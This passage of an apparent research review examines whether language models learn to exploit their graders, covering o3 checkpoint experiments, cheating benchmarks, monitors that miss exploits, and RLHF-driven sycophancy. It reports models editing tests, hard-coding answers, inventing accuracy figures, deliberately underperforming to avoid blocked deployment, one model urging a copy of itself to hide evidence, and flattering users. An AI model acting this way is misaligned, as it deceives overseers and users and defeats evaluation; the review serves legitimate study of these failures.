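| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Multi-step programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The average rise is clear but uneven. On the ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The evidence for a rise is weak on the multi-step exercises, which are closer than the short tasks to the work people give coding agents. The researchers don't know why. The exercises may bring out less reward-seeking, or the models may be less likely to recall the documents while working on them.

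The gaps that did not involve the grader changed much less, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to information about anyone's preferences. One of these gaps, between users and EU law, probably grew (probability 0.98), but only slightly.

The probabilities in the table account for the limited number of answers, but not for luck in training each copy. To check for this, the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents. At the end of training, the five copies used comprehensions between 82% and 86% of the time. This is reassuring, but any two samples shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so samples with no overlap would probably have produced more variation.

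### Models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is trying to do, so the researchers checked the method on models whose aims they had set. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, carry out tasks on behalf of a single party. They kept the attempts in which it did what that party wanted, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal. Training on these attempts produced three models, each aiming to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

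On short Python tasks, the method identified all three models correctly. For example, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. But on the other three sets of tasks in this check, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

The researchers blame that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, which made it harder to train towards users. This training was also the least successful of the three. When asked directly whom it aimed to please, the model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own parties 99% and 94% of the time. It still favoured users more than the original did on all four sets of tasks.

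This explanation is plausible, so the direction of a single gap doesn't reliably show whom a model serves. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence. For instance, if the documents about graders happen to be more persuasive than the documents about users, that should affect both versions.

The next check used models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research had used RL to train copies of gpt-oss-120b and of Kimi K2.5, another large language model, on programming tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these copies and the original models the same documents. On comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in the grader's favour rose as follows:

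| Model | Original | Trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more thoroughly than Kimi did, which fits these figures. The documents never mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change its loops when told what graders like. The training therefore seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader about satisfying graders.

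It is less clear that the cheating itself caused the rise, because the comparison doesn't include a copy of the model that had the same amount of RL on tests it couldn't edit. Such a copy might have shown part of the same rise if ordinary success on graded programming tasks also makes models attend to graders.

### What the models remembered

Comparing the grader's preferences with the developer's shows which side a model takes only if the model considers both. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned preferences from the documents in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's and hardly ever anyone else's. For instance, one late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, then used them without mentioning that the leadership wanted double ones.

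This partly brings back the problem that the second belief was supposed to solve. A model that remembers only the grader's preference might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake. It would then show a large gap without knowingly choosing the grader over anyone.

But selective memory may itself be a sign of a model's goals. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership could nearly always state the leadership's preference, but when that conflicted with EU law's preference, it stated the latter correctly only 27% of the time. It had been able to learn about the law, since it answered correctly every time when trained on the EU documents alone. So a reward-seeker might likewise recall the grader's preference most readily *because* it is a reward-seeker. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the gap harder to interpret, because the gap then measures what a model recalls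 as well as what it chooses.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often. On the ten sets with dilemmas, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, mentions rose from roughly 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Better recall alone could widen the gap, because a model has to recall a preference to act on it.

To check this, the researchers looked only at answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opposing party. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten sets, and none on several. It also didn't require the model to recall *both* preferences, so the model may have remembered the grader's preference and assumed that everyone else agreed.

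Another explanation, which the researchers have not tested directly, is that later checkpoints may think more about programming in general, and a grader is more closely associated with code than a company's leadership is. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code. If the model still sided with the grader, this explanation would look much weaker.

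### Side effects of the documents

Training on millions of words of invented documents could change more about a model than a few beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after this training, but some of their checks suggest that the training had side effects.

Before reading the documents, the three models trained to please a particular party chose that party's preferred action in 67% to 72% of cases. Afterwards, they did so in 37% to 46%. Each still favoured its own party over the other two, but the documents had weakened the tendency the researchers wanted to measure.

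After training on the documents, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat edited test files in only 2% of runs, no more often than the original model did after the same training. But it still sometimes cheated. On tasks with a test that no honest program could pass, it passed that test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original, often by writing a special case into its program.

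The models could also have realised that the documents were fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found only one answer, in which a model wondered whether what it remembered about grading was a red herring. But the search could only detect doubts that the models wrote down. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models, which may be better at noticing implanted beliefs.

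### More training, more ability and no safety training

The late o3 checkpoint was more capable than the early one, but it had also been through more RL, which gave it more opportunities to learn that thinking about a grader can increase reward. The rise therefore shows that this model became more sensitive to its grader during training, but not how much of the change came from greater ability. Separating the effects of ability and RL would require models that differ in ability but have had similar RL, or models of similar ability that have had different amounts of RL.

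All the o3 results also come from a single training run. Anthropic found that a different model's awareness of graders grew during training. This fits the same trend, but a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it.

It is unclear why reward-seeking grew during the o3 run. If it grew because smarter models have more to gain from the gap, the model probably learned it from conflict cases, where it could exploit its graders' mistakes. Yet OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking during this part of training. The model may have exploited subtler mistakes without anyone counting it as hacking. Or it may have learned to think about its grader mainly on tasks where doing so helped it do what its developers wanted. Meinke's theory allows for this second explanation, which doesn't require conflict cases.

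None of the o3 checkpoints had been through safety training, so the rates at which they broke promises don't apply to the released model. On the log task, misconduct had nearly disappeared by the time OpenAI released o3, and the released model followed the toy environment's hints less often than the late checkpoint did.

But safety training didn't improve everything. On the test in which a high score would block the model's deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of samples at the late checkpoint to 10.8% in the released o3. Reasoning about oversight also became more common on this test, rising from 23.5% to 54.5%. The finished gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI released also leaned towards the grader, before anyone trained it to cheat.

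In everyday use, explicit reasoning of this kind seems to be rare. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only what models wrote down, and they come from different models, so they can't be compared with each other or with the rates in the tests.

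### Two parties with different preferences

The programmer with the flawed sorting tests is a single judge whose scores don't match what she wants. These experiments instead involve two parties with conflicting stated preferences. OpenAI's leadership has an official policy on quotation marks, and the grader rewards something else. A model that follows the grader has chosen one stated preference over the other, and hasn't necessarily exploited anyone's mistake.

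The relationship between the grader and the developer is also ambiguous. The grader belongs to OpenAI, so a model could reasonably take it as the best guide to what the company wants in practice, much as a new employee might trust the automatic checks on the company's code over an old memo from the chief executive. On a question as trivial as quotation marks, following the checks would be a sensible way to do what the leadership wants.

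This reading is much less plausible for the broken promises. The documents described a leadership that strictly demanded honesty, and in at least one transcript the late checkpoint recalled this, recognised that it was about to deceive its supervisor, and did so anyway. This is closer to what the argument predicts, but the model was still choosing between the leadership and a grader with a different preference. A more direct test would use a single judge, keep its scoring the same, and change what the model believes the judge wants.

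## Whether more capable models exploit more

The experiments with o3 followed one model through its training, but the argument is about capable models in general. So researchers have also given many models the same tasks and counted how often each exploits a flaw in the scoring, with conflicting results.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early study by Pan and colleagues, found what the argument predicts. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the true reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, a planner might want both short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions, but the flawed reward gives one of these too little weight. More capable agents often did worse on the true reward than less capable ones, and sometimes their behaviour changed abruptly past a certain level of capability.

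Pan and colleagues could vary an agent's capability while keeping its reward fixed. Comparisons between commercial language models can't isolate capability in this way, because the models also differ in their data, RL and safety training.

### Tests on which stronger models cheat more

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. In one contest problem, for example, the right answer is 2 but the altered test accepts only 3. They told the models to follow the written instructions and to stop and report any flawed test, so any model that passed had cheated.

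ImpossibleBench compared eight models and found that those scoring higher on the original tasks, with unaltered tests, generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On contest problems with one wrong test, it did so only 2.9% of the time. Anthropic's models went against the trend, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheating less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

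These figures include only successful cheating. To succeed without rewriting the tests, a model must pass the altered test and all the sound ones, which usually requires fixing the real bug too. A weaker model that tries to cheat and fails is therefore counted as honest. A model can also look honest because it hardly attempts the work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 99 of 178 judged runs by the model Kimi K2.5 produced no experiments. Among the runs that did produce experiments, its reward-hacking rate was substantially higher, at 46.8%.

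More recent models have cheated in more elaborate ways. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

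METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours. For Sol, the estimate depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
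| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so by METR's usual method the model that cheated most was not the most capable. But this comparison is partly circular, because counting cheating as failure, even on tasks the model could have solved honestly, lowers the estimate for any model that cheats a lot.

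A third comparison uses the fact that SWE-bench's bugs come from public projects, which have long since fixed them. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 report from the coding company Cursor, measured how much models benefit from looking up the fix. Jain ran each model under standard conditions, with internet access and the project's full history, and again under strict conditions, without the history and with almost no internet access. The gap between the two scores is a rough estimate of what looking things up was worth. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with several programming languages, the results at each model's highest effort setting were as follows:

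| Model | Strict score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Each new version of Opus was more capable and had a bigger gap. The GPT models showed no such increase, although their gaps were bigger than Opus 4.6's. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the lowest strict score of the six and the second-largest gap. On SWE-bench Pro, another version of the benchmark, Composer's gap was 20.7 points, compared with 14.1 for Opus 4.8. More capable models therefore exploited more within the Opus series, but not across developers.

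Whether looking up a fix counts as an exploit is also debatable. Someone who only wants a bug fixed might be happy that the model found an existing solution. Jain counts it because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out the fix. The strict conditions may also have removed some legitimate help, such as online documentation. More direct evidence comes from an automated review that classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro as retrieved rather than derived.

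### Tests on which they don't

Stronger models had smaller reward-hacking gaps on *SpecBench*, where the gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The researchers measured capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The 30 tasks range from writing a program that reads a common data format to writing an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test needs both in one query.

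This is weak evidence that stronger models cheat less, because the gap also includes ordinary failure. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to the share of hidden tests that the model failed. Stronger models would have smaller gaps even if no model tried to fool a test, because their programs work better. Some programs were plainly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs in a table. Others had features that worked separately but failed together, which also happens to honest programmers.

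For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers counted a solution as reward hacking if it hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests, and used model judges and a check for edited files to detect this. Their May 2026 revision compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and measured capability by the share of problems solved. They found no significant trend in hacking over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability rose.

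Their definition leaves out partial solutions that happen to suit the tests, such as a program that solves small cases and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Counting these would greatly raise the rates for some models. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the problems with sound tests and submitted such partial solutions on another 20.7%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as training a small prediction model and reporting its accuracy. Every job had an honest solution and possible shortcuts. In one run, a model read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the trained model, along with invented accuracy figures. An automated check searched each run's logs for exploits like this. A person who reviewed 50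 flagged runs agreed with the check on 47, and a review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally good at the tasks, but of the two, only o3 exploited them at the standard difficulty. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is about 0.26, which is weak for so few models.

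Counting attempts as well as successes means that weak models that try to cheat and fail are included. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both in cybersecurity tasks, where a model has to break into a simulated system within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to go outside the rules, and AISI saw no clear trend with capability. However, the analysis covered only five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

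### When honest work is not enough

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. The gain from cheating is d(1 − s), where d is the chance of finding an exploit and s is the chance of honest success. On impossible tasks, s is always zero. On ordinary tasks, s rises with ability, which tends to offset any rise in d.

EvilGenie contains both kinds of task. It has 145 problems with sound tests and nine with faulty tests, which reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex tool hard-coded an answer once on the sound problems and four times on the faulty ones. Sonnet 4 did so three times on each set. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but both models hard-coded answers at a much higher rate on the faulty problems.

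Thaman made the tasks harder, but still possible, to solve honestly by adding data and tightening limits, while leaving the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, including two Claude models that had not exploited the standard ones, although neither of those two increases is statistically significant on its own.

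Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The formula can account for both results. Every task in ImpossibleBench has an s of zero, however easy the original was. But an easier original leaves less real work to do before the cheat succeeds, which raises d. Thaman's harder versions lower s without changing the exploits.

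If this is right, a fixed benchmark will tend to make each new generation of models look more honest. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that exploitation is moving to harder tasks instead of declining. *SpecBench* shows how much exploitation can grow with task size. Its worst gaps widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size and reached 100 points on the largest tasks.

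The formula describes what a model could gain in training, while these tests record what trained models do. One possible link is that models have learned to cheat when they are stuck. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for evidence of this in models' activations. They used everyday stories that contained no cheating to extract a direction that represents a task going badly. On impossible or difficult programming tasks, the signal along this direction rose in the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of this direction made a Qwen model cheat less, but subtracting more made it read failing tests as passing.

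Failure alone isn't enough to produce cheating, though. In GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the same signal separated runs that ended in cheating from honest successes, but not from honest failures. Models also don't always cheat most on tasks where honest work is hopeless. In *BAITBENCH*, the judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of decisions about a task with overlapping entities in its data, but in only 16.3% for a classification task whose data contained no signal to learn. Under the formula, the second task should have led to more cheating, unless its shortcut was harder to find or use.

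### Ability and reinforcement learning

More capable models have usually also had more RL, as with the o3 checkpoints. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, treats ability and RL as separate hypotheses about why models exploit more. RL might teach a model to persist, to try unlikely solutions when it has nothing better, and to think about how people evaluate it. Ability might matter mainly as a threshold, because a model can't carry out an exploit that is too difficult for it. The post leaves open what further ability does beyond that threshold.

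To separate the effect of general ability from that of RL, Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training consisted mostly of imitating good answers, while R1-Zero skipped that step and was trained with RL. R1-Zero solved only slightly more of the tasks (81.2%, compared with 77.8% for V3), but its exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. The difference in exploit rates was similar in all four families of tasks, which makes general ability an unlikely explanation.

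RL alone may not explain why R1-Zero exploited more than V3. R1-Zero also lacked V3's training on good answers, which may be why V3 exploited less. Thaman accepts that the comparison doesn't isolate RL. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with exploit rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for the more RL-heavy o1 and 11.8% for o3, which is also more RL-heavy, but outsiders know much less about how those models differ.

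Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared open models before and after RL for reasoning. They used eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, but it can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

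In all four pairs, the model with RL exploited more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair, whose starting version had already learned to imitate the reasoning of RL-trained models. The average increase was 301% on the programming tasks and 43% on the others, which fits with much of this RL being on mathematics and programming.

Here too, RL changed the models' abilities as well as their tendencies. The researchers had tried to choose exploits that take little skill, but some of the starting models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to reach the exploit. The researchers also could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

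Researchers can also vary ability by letting the same model think for longer. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but three of the differences were within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning at all. In Jain's tests, the gap for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual was 5.2 points at the lowest effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at the maximum. On average, extra thinking increases exploitation slightly, by far less than the difference between V3 and R1-Zero.

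Beigi and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same RL, and the smallest barely learned to hack while the larger ones hacked often. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend for models that answer questions about images, with larger models hacking less under the same reward. A better-designed reward also reduced hacking, but a 32-billion-parameter model trained with it still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. The two results are compatible if a model needs some minimum ability to find an exploit and, beyond that, gets better at the real task faster than at cheating, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

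### Differences between developers

Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited Thaman's standard tasks, while o3 did so in almost one in eight cases. The choice of tasks and the amount of RL don't explain this difference. Opus 4.5 also had RL, as part of broader training for safety and helpfulness. AISI suspects that the details of training, including alignment training, matter more than raw capability. That seems likely, but developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to identify which details matter.

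In Jain's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had a much larger gap than OpenAI's GPT models, so the evidence doesn't support a simple conclusion that Anthropic has solved the problem and OpenAI hasn't. When Zhong and colleagues let models end an impossible task by flagging it for a person, cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Some of the OpenAI models' cheating may therefore have come from having no convenient way to give up.

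A single model can look honest on one test and dishonest on another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for its hacking on EvilGenie's sound problems, but it was one of the two models that exploited least in the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Opus 4.6 gained less than one point from standard conditions in Jain's tests. But according to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR found that it tried to hack the scoring in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, advises against pooling such rates and draws no general conclusion about scale from them.

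### Exploits that nobody notices

If better models hide their exploits better, the rate that researchers detect could fall while the true rate rises. Zhong and colleagues could measure how much a monitor misses because every pass on their tasks was a cheat. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Opus 4.1 had described the wrong behaviour that a test required as "backward compatibility".

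ImpossibleBench and Jain's comparison of standard and strict scores can find cheating without a monitor, and both found more exploitation in stronger models, at least in some families. EvilGenie, Thaman's benchmark and AISI's tests depend on noticing exploits, and none found a general rise with capability. Stronger models hiding their exploits better could explain this difference. But the tests differ in many other ways, and METR, which also has to notice cheating, found a great deal of it in Sol.

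METR took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. In some of the reported incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It doesn't think tests before release can settle whether such models really behave better, because this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

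Exploits can also become more serious without becoming more frequent. Rogero finds mixed evidence that more capable models hack more often, but much clearer evidence that their hacks are more sophisticated. In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. A table of rates counts that run as one attempt, the same as a web search for the answer.

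### What a rate leaves out about motives

Models with very different motives can have high rates of exploitation. The US standards agency NIST defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that intention. This is sensible for deciding whether to trust a score, but it counts misunderstandings and deliberate deception equally. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half of the time, and some may have misread the rules.

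A low exploit rate is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a lack of either skill or inclination. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment that separates the two. The research group trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them, so they were about equally skilled. Without that request, GPT-OSS was much more inclined to cheat, using an exploit in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

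Even a model's readiness to cheat doesn't show what it is aiming at. In one of Thaman's tasks, a model has to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 looked through the task's folders, found an index that the grader used and copied the answers from it, taking only two steps. The instructions didn't mention the index or forbid opening it. The benchmark records an exploit whether o3 was after the score or thought the index was a legitimate shortcut.

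## Human raters and model judges that can be misled

Human raters and model judges read an answer together with any argument that comes with it, so a model can raise its score by making a wrong answer more convincing. Persuasion doesn't work on a test suite, though a model can still trick one. In the o3 experiments, the grader and OpenAI's leadership were two parties with different preferences. With a human rater, the gap can exist within one person, who wants a right answer but approves a wrong one because it reads well.

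### Wrong answers that convinced people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. On a programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

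The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes to check each reading answer against the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

During training, the researchers used automatic scores in place of these raters. On the reading task, they tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

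| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

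The trained reading model invented statistics that raters found authoritative. It also argued consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the earlier model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

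The reading result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, they could not check which answer was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which the critics estimate was not enough to settle the question in 86% to 88% of examples. The model could rarely work out the right answer and lost no reward by being wrong, so sounding convincing was the main way left to earn reward.

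The critics first reproduced the original training result with the general reward model. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the whole passage, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the improvement.

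The programming experiment had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or repeat either study with human raters.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that real raters in a hurry can't check a long text, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage imitates such a rater. They also pointed out that common training software cuts off long texts, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. The critics answered that the paper mentioned none of this and presented its training as standard.

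The claim in the reply is narrower than the one in the paper. The reading experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade people when it usually can't find the right answer and its judge can't check, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. This is like the impossible programming tasks, where honest skill gets no reward. Once the critics restored the passages, honest work was rewarded and the model got better at it.

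Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

### Why agreement earns reward

Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and X is wrong. The user wants the right answer but may still give a higher rating to a reply that agrees. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such replies sycophancy. It is a conflict case whenever raters reward agreement even though they want accuracy.

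In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider two reasons why a rater might reward a reply that agrees with a user's mistake. The rater may share the mistake and think the reply is accurate, or may know better and still prefer the reply that seems kinder. In the first case, the rater would withdraw the rating on learning the truth. The second case is harder to classify because the rater already knows the truth, and the rating conflicts with what the rater ultimately wants only if the rater would put accuracy first on reflection.

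To measure how often reward models share this bias, the researchers collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and favoured the correcting replies on the rest. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also found biases towards sycophantic, long and overconfident answers in five high-quality reward models.

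Shapira and colleagues work out what training does with such a bias in an idealised case, where it finds the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model. Their result implies that

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(t·r) over the original model's agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies, r is the reward, and t measures how strongly training favors replies with higher reward.

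Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one, and t is 1. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing 40% of the time, but one that agreed 0.1% of the time would rise only to about 0.3%. Mild training therefore has little effect on a model that is confident of the truth. But if t is 10, the model that started at 0.1% ends up agreeing about 96% of the time.

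Harder training also gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies. A few flattering replies that score very highly can then push the model towards agreement, even if flattering replies score badly on average. A more capable model may be better at writing these high-scoring replies, although the analysis takes the model's range of replies as given.

The researchers tested whether flattery changed in the predicted direction by sampling several replies to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, flattery became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. The highest-scoring policy would flatter some users and correct others, so a model would have to predict which mistakes its judge rewards to get the highest score.

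### The GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect such ratings, which in April 2025 helped produce a model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

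The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the shift worse.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. People had liked the replies when they read them, which was a poor guide to whether they would want such an assistant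 for long.

This is good evidence that what a judge rewards and what the judge wants do conflict in commercial training, and that a model can be rewarded for following the score when they do. It tells us less about capability, because OpenAI's explanation concerns a change in how it judged the model. OpenAI did not suggest that the model had become clever enough to distinguish what its raters rewarded from what they wanted. The company also changed several things at once and did not report how much the thumbs data contributed by itself.

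### Does flattery grow with model size?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. This fit the argument, because a larger model should be better at working out what its user wants to hear. But most measurements from 2026 show the opposite trend or no clear trend.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models with correct and incorrect opinions in their prompts. The opinions swayed every model to some extent, but larger models kept their correct answers more reliably. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small open models score images of fantasy characters and found that sycophancy fell steeply with size (a correlation of −0.96). However, size is a poor predictor of how sycophantic a particular model is. In *SyPS* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters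 was the least sensitive to social cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion.

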